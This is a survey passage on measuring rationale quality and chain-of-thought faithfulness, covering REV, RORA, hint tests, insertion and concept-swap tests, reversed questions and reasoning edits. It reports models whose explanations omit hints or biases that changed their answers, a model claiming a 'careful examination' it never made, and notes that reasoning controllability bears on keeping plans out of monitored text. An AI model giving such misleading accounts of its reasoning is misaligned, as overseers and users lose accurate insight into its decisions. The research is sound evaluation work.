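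They then trained two evaluators on gold labels and human rationales. The evaluator g′ receives only the vacuous rationale b, while g receives b and the real rationale r. For a single example, the two entropies become two surprises, and the difference between them is the score:

REV = −log g′[b](y) − (−log g[r, b](y)) = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

A positive score means the rationale makes the label more probable than the restatement alone does. A score of zero means the rationale adds nothing, and a negative score means it makes the label less probable. The score for a test set is the average over its examples.

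V-information can't be negative, because the best available model could always ignore the extra text. But scores for single examples can be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which still uses the framework, points this out for the version without a baseline. An average REV score can also be negative, because the evaluators learned from human rationales and may do badly with other kinds.

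### Three rationales for "refrigerator"

Suppose g′ assigns "refrigerator" a probability of 0.40 from the vacuous rationale alone. Adding the informative rationale that cold slows spoilage raises this to 0.80. Adding a second restatement leaves it at 0.40, and adding the contradictory rationale that cold ruins mushrooms lowers it to 0.10. With natural logarithms, the REV scores are log(0.80/0.40) = 0.69, log(0.40/0.40) = 0 and log(0.10/0.40) = −1.39.

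LAS and RQ use the question alone as their baseline, so suppose that an evaluator given only the question also gives "refrigerator" 0.40. Both measures record only whether the label ranks first. With five options, a label at 0.40 may or may not rank first, so the table gives both cases. LAS and RQ have the same single-example scores here because "refrigerator" is both the model's answer and the gold label.

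| Rationale | Probability with it | REV | LAS or RQ, if "refrigerator" already led | LAS or RQ, if another option led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| Vacuous | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contradictory | 0.10 | −1.39 | −1 | 0 |

The accuracy-based measures don't distinguish the informative rationale from the vacuous one if "refrigerator" was already ahead, or the vacuous rationale from the contradictory one if another option was ahead. Averaging over thousands of questions recovers some of the lost detail, so these measures are better suited to comparing large sets of rationales than to judging a single one.

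The table also assumes that a restatement leaves the probability unchanged, which favors LAS and RQ. A real evaluator can take "refrigerator" from the restatement, which may correct a wrong prediction.

LAS and RQ differ when the model is wrong. If a rationale about light changes the evaluator's prediction from the correct answer, "refrigerator", to the model's answer, "windowsill", the single-example score is 1 for LAS and −1 for RQ. REV is probably positive, because y is "windowsill" in this case.

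### How REV compares with human judgement

Chen and colleagues tested REV mainly on ECQA, the better of the two sets of human explanations for CommonsenseQA. They compared these human explanations with rationales from three versions of T5. The first version explained the gold label, the second answered and then explained, and the third wrote a rationale and then chose an answer.

Crowd workers judged all four kinds of rationale for 230 questions, with three workers for each rationale. A rationale that did not justify the answer received −1. Workers rated the others from 0 to 3 for how much they added beyond the question and answer. Human rationales scored highest, followed by T5's rationales for gold labels, those it wrote after answering, and those it wrote before answering. REV gave the same order, as did versions of it with three other evaluator models. LAS and RQ also put human rationales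 first, but reversed the last two places. They also gave high scores to vacuous rationales, which REV scored low.

A ranking of four groups is little evidence, and REV's advantage there depends on one pair. The result for vacuous rationales is clearer, though Chen and colleagues designed REV to produce it.

They then scored the same four sources on four datasets. QuaRTz, the only one not yet introduced, contains questions about how one quantity changes with another. Each question comes with a relevant fact, which they used as the human rationale.

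| Dataset | Human rationale | T5, given the gold label | T5, answer first | T5, rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| CoS-E | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| QuaRTz | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| e-SNLI | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With natural logarithms, 0.79 means that a typical rationale roughly doubled the label's probability. ECQA's human explanations scored well above those in CoS-E, which is consistent with CoS-E's known quality problems. On CoS-E, the model's explanations of gold labels also scored higher than the human ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the tiny e-SNLI scores to explanations that merely follow a pattern such as "A implies B". Comparisons between rows are less reliable than those within a row, because each dataset had its own pair of evaluators. All the scores are for T5 models from the early 2020s and do not measure how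 well current models explain themselves.

In another test, crowd workers judged whether each of 250 rationales that GPT-3 had written for gold labels supported its label. Chen and colleagues counted a positive REV score as "supports" and found 80% agreement with the workers. They report "support rates" of 35% for LAS and 23% for RQ, but these are the shares of rationales with positive scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the 80%. Another 56% of the rationales scored exactly zero under LAS, and 60% did under RQ. A zero may only mean that the evaluator could already answer the question, so it doesn't show whether the rationale supports the label.

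### Similar REV scores at different levels of accuracy

Chain-of-thought prompting had improved models' arithmetic but hardly helped them on CommonsenseQA. To look into why, Chen and colleagues used REV to score the chains of thought of two now-outdated models, OpenAI's GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) and Google's LaMDA (137 billion parameters).

| Model | Accuracy | Average REV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 77% | 0.92 |
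| LaMDA | 59% | 0.99 |

GPT-3 was right far more often, but LaMDA's rationales had slightly higher REV scores. Within each model, the scores were distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. Most were positive, and the two averages were close, especially for GPT-3. Chen and colleagues conclude that both models usually wrote reasons that supported whatever answer they then gave. That may partly explain why the reasoning steps improved accuracy so little, since a chain of thought that supports a wrong option leads the model to choose it.

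This result is possible because REV uses gold labels only to train the evaluators. When researchers score a new rationale, y is the answer that came with it, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether that answer is right. Chen and colleagues therefore call REV orthogonal to accuracy and recommend reporting the two together. Someone who judged these models by REV alone would have rated LaMDA marginally better and missed that it got 41% of the questions wrong.

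This single comparison of two models on one dataset shows that REV and accuracy can diverge in practice, but they might be more closely related for other models and tasks.

### What a high REV score leaves open

Chen and colleagues list as limitations that REV rewards rationales that defend wrong answers well and that it doesn't check facts. They tested sentences from a general knowledge base that contained the right answer to an ECQA question but didn't explain it. These averaged 0.26, against 1.14 for the human explanations, so REV did detect most of the difference. But for a question about where to put a car near your house, the false sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, close to the 0.48 for the human explanation that a driveway is a place near the house for a car.

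They found something similar when they added noise to T5's input. Asked what is likely to happen if you do housework all day, T5 without noise answered "get tired" and repeated this as its reason, which received a REV score of 1.36. With heavy noise, it answered "backache" and defined this as being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line, which scored 1.33. The first score is as worrying as the second, because a reason that only repeats the answer should score near zero.

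When T5 gave its answer before its rationale, REV stayed steady on average up to a fairly high level of noise, while RQ fell along with accuracy. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that REV was working properly, because T5 was still writing reasonable-sounding support for its wrong answers, but some of that support was clearly unreasonable.

REV's agreement with crowd workers doesn't show that it measures correctness either. In the ECQA study, workers were instructed to ignore wrong answers and logical mistakes, so their ratings are evidence only that REV measures how well a rationale supports an answer and how much new information it adds.

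REV scores also depend on the evaluator model. The four evaluators gave the same order for the ECQA rationales but measured different amounts of information in them, so a score means little unless the evaluator is named. An evaluator trained on poor human rationales may also learn the wrong idea of what supports an answer. Chen and colleagues tried only one way of writing the vacuous baseline.

REV doesn't test faithfulness, because its evaluators receive only text and a label and have no access to the model that wrote them. Suppose again that a model picks "refrigerator" because of a note in the prompt but explains that grocers chill their mushrooms. The explanation gets the same REV score as it would if that reasoning had produced the answer.

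### Rationales that give the answer away

The baseline includes the answer so that REV doesn't reward a rationale for repeating it. But if the restatement makes the answer obvious, even a good rationale can add almost nothing to the score. For example, if g′ already gives the label a probability of 0.99, REV can't exceed about 0.01. This ceiling might be another reason for the tiny scores on e-SNLI, where a baseline sentence such as "one sentence implies another" is almost the label itself.

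Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, took a different approach. They measure new information relative to the question and try to make the evaluator ignore any words that give the answer away. Hanjie Chen, who led the work on REV, was part of the team. The method has three steps:

1. A very simple model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone, and the researchers calculate which words it relies on. The model is too weak to reason, so these are probably giveaways, such as "True" in "The answer is True".
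2. Another model rewrites only those words, once for each possible label. The same rationale now appears with "True" and with "False", while the correct label stays the same.
3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it towards clues that work equally well in each. The giveaway words no longer help, but the facts in the rationale still do.

The RORA score is this evaluator's average log probability of the label given the question and rationale, minus the log probability given the question alone.

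To test it, Jiang and colleagues used StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that each take several facts to answer. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the facts include that he is a person and that people can ride horses. A good measure should give the facts a high score, give them about the same score with "The answer is True" added, and give low scores to a restatement or to the bare answer.

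| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Restatement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

The measures use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. RORA behaved as intended. REV and RQ scored the bare answer at least as high as anything else. LAS was undefined when every rationale stated the answer, because its non-leaking group was empty, which made its formula divide by zero.

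REV did better on ECQA, where it ranked the human explanations well above restatements and bare answers. But its evaluators receive only the restatement and the rationale, not the question, so the question's wording can count as new information. When Jiang and colleagues submitted the question as its own rationale, it scored 0.436 on REV, higher than any real rationale in their experiments.

They also had people rate rationales by four models for 229 StrategyQA questions. People ranked GPT-4 first, followed by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5, and RORA and RQ gave the same order. REV put Flan-T5 first and GPT-3.5 last. For individual rationales, the correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. RORA is clearly better here, but its correlation accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings, so it is a poor way to grade a single rationale, though a reasonable way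 to compare models.

When Jiang and colleagues made the penalty in RORA's third step too strong, the evaluator also unlearned useful content, and the scores fell towards zero. RORA doesn't check facts or consistency, and the people who rated the rationales were told not to judge factual accuracy.

RORA also fails FRAME's first axiom by design, because it gives the bare answer one of the lowest scores. A researcher who wants to know whether a rationale and an answer belong together might accept the axiom, but it is the wrong test for RORA, which measures what a reader learns from the rationale.

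### Language models as judges

Some recent work uses ratings from a large language model instead of trained evaluators. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a paper on misinformation detection, Qwen3-235B-A22B rates rationales from 1 to 5 for informativeness, meaning new knowledge beyond the claim being checked. This is close to what REV measures. A separate rating for misleadingness is based on comparing the rationale with the gold label, so a persuasive defence of a wrong verdict can be rated both informative and misleading.

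Other researchers define informativeness differently. In *SciVQR* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, it means that a model's reasoning includes all the essential details of a reference solution. The test's "faithfulness" score measures how closely the steps follow that solution, not whether they reflect what produced the model's answer. A correct but unusual argument could score badly on both. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) rates 12 attributes separately, including informativeness, faithfulness and plausibility, instead of giving a single verdict.

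*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) stays closer to the older method. It identifies the answer that the reasoning supports, then checks separately whether the model gives that answer and whether the model's answer matches the gold label. This separates bad rationales from wrong answers, which RQ conflates. The paper also scores whether each step connects the question to the answer or only explains the question.

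Getting a rating from a language model takes much less work than RORA, which needs several rounds of training. But a REV score of zero means that the rationale adds nothing to a restatement, while the meaning of a 3 out of 5 depends on the judge and the wording of its instructions. Crowd workers gave higher ratings to explanations that gave away the answer, and a language model might do the same. A simple check is to add "The answer is True" to a set of rationales and see whether the judge's ratings for informativeness go up.

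## Testing faithfulness by changing the question

Deleting a note from the prompt can show whether it produced the answer "refrigerator", which REV can't show. If the model then answers "windowsill", the note had changed its answer, and an explanation that omits the note is wrong about the cause.

In many faithfulness tests, a researcher asks a question, changes one thing in it and asks again in a fresh conversation. If the answer changes, the researcher checks whether the explanation mentions the altered detail. This method works on models whose internals outsiders can't see, and it doesn't depend on anyone finding the explanation convincing. But it only detects influences that the researcher thought of changing. Simulatability tests such as Normalized Simulatability Gain also use altered questions, while other tests edit the reasoning text instead.

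### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes two of its hints, a suggested answer in the prompt and a set of worked examples in which the answer is always (A). An explanation counts as unfaithful if the hint changes the model's answer but the chain of thought never mentions the hint. In the paper's simplified illustration, a model correctly works out that 3! is 1×2×3, or 6. When the user suggests 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and chooses that answer. A reader of the second chain of thought would see an ordinary arithmetic mistake and no sign of the suggestion.

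Anthropic ran a test of this kind on reasoning models in April 2025. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rates don't cover other cases, so they don't mean that 75% of Claude's chains of thought are unfaithful. Some of the omissions may come from brevity, as Zaman and Srivastava found with repeated attempts.

Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the hint as a hint, so nobody should expect the model to report it. This is a fair defence against the charge that the model is concealing something, but a reader who relies on the explanation will still be wrong about what produced the answer.

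### Inserted words

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) made a less conspicuous change by adding a word or short phrase to the question. They trained T5 models to answer and explain, and trained another T5 model to find insertions that would change the answers. In one example, the first sentence described a man in a black suit and the second described "a tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral", because not all men are tall. When "blue" was inserted before "suit" in the second sentence, the model answered "contradiction" and explained that "A man is not a tall person." Adding the colour changed the answer, but the explanation was still about height.

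For 31% to 37% of e-SNLI examples, depending on the model, Atanasova and colleagues found at least one insertion that changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. The range was 49% to 59% on CoS-E and 43% to 52% on ComVE, where the task is to pick which of two sentences violates common sense. These figures come from a search for failures, and a longer search would probably find more, so they aren't estimates of how often explanations are unfaithful. An inserted word might also change the answer by redirecting the model to another part of the question, though Atanasova and colleagues assume this is rare.

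They also built new questions out of the explanations. If an explanation gives sufficient reasons for an answer, the model should give the same answer when given only those reasons. One model explained that people talking doesn't mean they are having a chat. But when given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair, it answered that the second followed from the first. On e-SNLI, 8% to 10% of explanations failed this test, and on ComVE, 23% to 40% did. The test is hard to apply elsewhere because it needs either explanations that follow a template or a task with a suitable format.

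### Why mentioning everything should not count

A model can pass the inserted-word test every time by copying out the whole question as its explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore argue that an explanation should mention influential words more often than words that made no difference. Suppose researchers make 100 insertions, with these invented results:

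| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Answer stays the same | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The original test uses only the first row and gives a score of 12 out of 20, or 60%. The phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, uses all four counts:

phi = (12 × 64 − 8 × 16) / √(20 × 80 × 28 × 72) = 640 / 1,796 ≈ 0.36

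A phi of 1 means that the explanations mention exactly the words that change the answer, and 0 means that mentioning a word is unrelated to whether it changes the answer. Suppose a model copies 95% of questions into its explanations, whether or not the inserted word matters. If 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer, the model mentions 19 of those and 76 of the other 80. It scores 95% on the original test, but its phi is 0. If it copies every question, it scores 100% on the original test and phi is undefined, because the mentions never vary.

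Hint tests have the same weakness. A model that began each chain of thought by listing everything in the prompt would acknowledge every hint without revealing which items affected its answer.

Siegel and colleagues' first version of the measure, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), also accounts for how much the probabilities of the answers change. An insertion that raises an option's probability from 49% to 51% may change the top answer, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not. CCT measures each shift by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the options' probabilities. With two options, the distances in these examples are 0.02 and 0.48. CCT is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The simpler version, phi-CCT, is the calculation above. It needs only the text of the answers, so it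 can be used when a company doesn't release its model's probabilities.

The correction made a large difference for Llama 2 70B. When the model answered before explaining, its explanations omitted 24% of answer-changing insertions on ECQA and 29% on e-SNLI, so they looked slightly more faithful on ECQA. But its CCT score was only 0.08 on ECQA, compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations were long and often repeated the question, so they mentioned inserted words whether or not those words mattered.

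### Long explanations and rare changes

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) then tested 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets. Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT, compared with 9% for the original test. They also proved that a model whose explanations mention insertions regardless of their influence on its answers can get a perfect score on the original test but can't score above zero on CCT or phi-CCT.

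The scores can still be gamed in less trivial ways. The inserted words were all adjectives and adverbs, so a model trained on these scores might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs. The measures also check only whether a word appears, so an illogical explanation can score well if it contains the right words.

Verbosity also mattered. Qwen 2.5 72B seemed more faithful on both correlations when the researchers told it to be concise rather than comprehensive. Few insertions change an answer (only 1.4% did for this model on ComVE), so a long explanation has many more chances to mention an irrelevant word than a relevant one. In the invented example, the model mentions 60% of influential words and 20% of the rest. If only 20 of 1,000 insertions changed the answer, phi would fall from 0.36 to 0.14 at those same rates. A phi-CCT score therefore depends partly on how often the insertions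 change the answer, which has nothing to do with the explanations.

Siegel and colleagues' alternative, F-AUROC, treats mentions as a classifier's guesses about which words changed the answer. They ask for explanations of five lengths, plot the mention rate for words that changed the answer against the rate for words that didn't at each length, and measure the area under the outline of the points. The score runs from 0.5, for uninformative mentions, to 1. A single point with rates of 60% and 20% gives a score of 0.70, regardless of how often the answer changes.

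Larger and more accurate models scored better on all of these measures. Siegel and colleagues interpret this result cautiously because their questions tested ordinary common sense. On such questions, an accurate model's real reasons are probably ones that people would approve of, so stating them has little downside. The trend may not hold when the real reason is a bias.

### Changing a concept

Language models, like the people they imitate, rarely explain decisions by citing single words. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes whole concepts, such as a patient's symptoms or a job applicant's sex. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the sexes and left everything else alone, GPT-3.5 chose the older candidate, now the woman, 70% of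 the time. Its explanations in both versions cited age, skills and personality but never mentioned sex.

To turn this into a score, a second language model lists the concepts in a question and writes versions that change or remove each one. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version and estimate two numbers per concept:

- the causal effect, which is how far the distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence)
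- the explanation-implied effect, which is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence

Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across the concepts in a question. Because a question may contain only a few concepts, a statistical model pools information from the whole dataset. The table gives the resulting scores with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
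|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model ranks first in both columns, but each column is based on 30 questions and the intervals overlap heavily, so the ranking is weak evidence. The individual cases are more useful. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was "generally incompetent". The models nearly always declined to choose, and the GPT models explained that the evidence was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. Those references had evidently contributed to the refusals, probably because of safety training, but the explanations didn't mention them.

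One medical question described a patient who had collapsed. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers most, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect, so a doctor checking the explanations would be checking the wrong evidence.

A single faithfulness score doesn't show which of these failures are more serious. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social-bias questions, but it was more likely than GPT-4o to leave out the influence of a social bias. GPT-4o more often left out the influence of what seemed to be a safety measure. The method also has trouble with correlated concepts, since changing one at a time can miss their joint effect.

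### Reversing the question

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X, without adding anything to the prompt. The questions compared properties such as the length of books or the location of places. A model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself if the two items differ.

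Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one example, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might seem acceptable alone, but no consistent rule would produce both.

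The researchers collected ten answers to each question in 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
3. The version it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

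The last two conditions help to separate a systematic bias from a model that simply finds one version harder. These are the rates for ten of the models:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (before instruction training) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
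| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04% |

The wording of a question might instead affect which facts a model recalls, and the model might then reason faithfully from those facts to its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues can't rule this out for every pair. But in some unfaithful pairs (a median of 18% across models), the model switched arguments without changing its facts, so differences in recall can't explain the switch. They also found signs of the bias in a model's internal activity before it began to reason.

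The lowest rates call for some caution because the researchers estimate that about 2% of the questions are still ambiguous, which is more than the unfaithfulness rate of several models. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, and these fell after the researchers removed more ambiguous questions. The differences at the top of the table are much more reliable. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed near 13% at three randomness settings.

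A reversed pair can reveal a problem only when the model gets one version wrong. To look for unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers, Arcuschin and colleagues used problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, wrote that it had made a "careful examination of the constraints", and concluded that no solution existed for any n of 2 or more. The answer was correct, but the text contained no such examination. Reasoning models took these shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same three companies.

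### When answers stop moving

Hint tests become less informative as models improve, because the tests can only examine cases where a hint changes the answer, and these become rarer. Suppose hints change 200 answers out of 1,000 and the model acknowledges the hint in 50 of them. The acknowledgement rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 31%. If a later model follows only 20 hints and acknowledges 5, the rate is still 25%, but the interval widens to 11% to 47%. Those 20 cases may also be unusual, such as questions on which the model would otherwise have guessed.

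Counting unchanged answers as passes makes the test a worse measure of faithfulness. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran the hint test on GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, it scored 99% or 100% on three tasks because the hints had no effect on it. Resistance to hints is good, but it isn't evidence that a model's explanations mention the influences that do change its answers.

Making subtler changes to the question only postpones the problem. In the reversal test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking produced only two unfaithful pairs out of 4,834, which is too few to learn much about what its explanations leave out.

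Developers now measure other properties of reasoning text too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which reports its tests of the two models, has a section on "chain of thought controllability" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Controllability generally means how far a model can alter its reasoning text on demand. It matters for monitoring because a model with little control over that text would struggle to keep a plan out of it. But even a model with no such control could leave out a hint that changed its answer, so a controllability score can't replace a faithfulness score.

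### Comparing the inputs behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, gives a score even when no edit would change the answer. It uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each input word raises or lowers the probability of an output, averaged over many versions of the input with different words hidden. The researchers calculate these contributions once for the answer and once for the explanation, scale them to make them comparable, and take the cosine similarity of the two lists. A score of 1 means the input words contributed to the answer and the explanation in the same proportions.

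On three tasks, average scores for explanations written after the answer ranged from −0.19 to 0.25 across 11 models, so the two sets of contributions had little in common. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than the base versions.

Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP and the tests based on edits all measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. In their view, a faithful explanation must be self-consistent, but self-consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a model could produce consistent answers and explanations by unrelated internal routes. This is a good reason not to treat passing a test as proof of faithfulness. A failure is more informative. If swapping two applicants' sexes reverses a decision, sex affected the decision, whatever happened inside the model.

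A faithful explanation may not need a high CC-SHAP score. A model might correctly name the one word that decided its answer while drawing on many other input words to write a readable sentence.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Their Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank contains over 85,000 answers by two small Llama models and 428,000 explanations. They replaced Shapley values with two methods that need less computation: LIME, which hides words and measures how the output changes, and Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG), which uses the model's internal gradients. They also recommend comparing the rank order of the words rather than the sizes of their contributions.

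The choice of similarity measure can matter a great deal. Suppose the words "mushrooms", "kept" and "fresh" contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to an answer, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to its explanation. The cosine similarity is 0.46, which suggests moderate agreement, but the rank correlation is −1 because the order is reversed.

Rank correlation also separated explanations of the same answer more clearly than cosine similarity did. For Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, the worst of five explanations averaged 0.05 and the best 0.32 with rank correlation, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 with cosine similarity. A wide spread helps in picking out the best explanation, but it doesn't show that the measure is right, since a noisy score would spread out too.

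The scores were nearly the same for right and wrong answers, with rank correlations never differing by more than about 0.01. The scores depended far more on the method. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.18 on ECQA with LIME and 0.42 with LIG. Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer their higher-scoring explanations. Scores also rose on other datasets, without loss of accuracy, but improvements on one method didn't carry over to the other. If the training had made explanations more faithful in general, scores should probably have risen with both methods.

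### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

A user can also ask the model what would have changed its answer. If a system rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high-risk, for example, it might tell the doctor that it would have rated the patient low-risk at 110. This explanation is unusually easy to check, because anyone can enter 110 and see whether the rating changes.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on simplified data about incomes, house prices and heart disease. They first collected each model's answer for every possible combination of features, so they knew where its answers changed. When they asked for any counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that did change their answer, but it was often extreme. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 set every feature to its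 largest value in 46% of cases. A reader who is told that a 10,000-square-foot house with five bedrooms is expensive learns very little about the point at which o3's answer changes.

When asked for the smallest change that would alter their answer, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the share of counterfactuals that did change the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, only 15% were the smallest possible change. Unstable answers don't explain this, since the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B and 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. Neither more capable models nor those that reasoned at length did consistently better, though all seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

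Models also give unreliable accounts of how they arrive at such explanations. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines three models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. None used a formal procedure to work out which features mattered. Claude acknowledged using a rule of thumb, ChatGPT-5 claimed formal methods that the researchers couldn't confirm, and Llama 3.1 8B named different methods for different records in the same dataset. Anyone who plans to act on a model's counterfactual should therefore first put the altered question to the model in a new conversation.

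## Testing faithfulness by changing the reasoning

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so researchers can also edit the reasoning without changing the question. If a model writes that cold slows spoilage and then answers "refrigerator", they can delete or reverse that sentence and have the model answer from the altered text. If the answer changes to match the edit, the model was using the text, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret.

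### Four edits

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried four edits to the chains of thought of an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. They collected 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences each, for every question in eight multiple-choice tests. Each edit checks for a different way the text could misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

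- **Early answering.** The researchers cut the text off after each sentence and ask for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer at an early cut, it probably wrote the remaining sentences to fit a settled conclusion.
- **Added mistakes.** A second model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error, and the first model continues from there. If the final answer stays the same, the model may not have been relying on that sentence.
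- **Paraphrase.** Another model, which can't see the question, rewords the beginning of the text. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that human readers would miss.
- **Filler tokens.** Rows of dots replace the text. If accuracy rises above that of direct answers, the model can use the extra computing time for work that its written steps need not describe.

The model's answer depended on its written reasoning in one question, where 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%.

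For the first two edits, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the original text remained. They reported the area over this curve as a score, where 0 means the edits never changed the answer and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the text.

| Test | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
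|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. A model can also depend on its reasoning without gaining much accuracy from it. LogiQA had the second-highest scores for dependence on reasoning, although reasoning raised accuracy there by only about one point.

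The other two edits showed no sign of hidden reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with dots never raised accuracy, and paraphrasing it hardly changed accuracy. This is good evidence about one model from 2023, but later models could behave differently.

Zaman and Srivastava describe a later version of the dots test that replaces the whole chain of thought with a single "..." and classifies the original as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Lanham and colleagues tested whether dots made the model more accurate, so results from the two versions aren't comparable.

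### When the answer doesn't change

A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning will usually give the same answer when its reasoning is edited. That probably explains much of the ARC Easy result, since the model was right 96% of the time without any reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, answers changed less often for larger models and for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models often reason less faithfully, but the larger models may have needed the text less. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) raises a similar objection in its title.

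The model may also reach the answer in more than one way. Barez and colleagues give the example of √144, which a model might recall as a fact, calculate, and match to similar problems at once. Deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from the written reasoning then leaves the answer at 12, even if that fact helped produce it.

In the added-mistakes test, the model continues writing after the error and can correct it. If it does, the final answer stays the same, just as it would if the model had ignored the text, even though the model read it closely.

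A changed answer can also be misleading. Barez and colleagues warn that edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change because the unfamiliar text confuses the model. The variation between runs that Herrewijnen and colleagues point out affects these tests as well, so these tests too need repeated runs and harmless edits for comparison.

### Making a model unlearn a step

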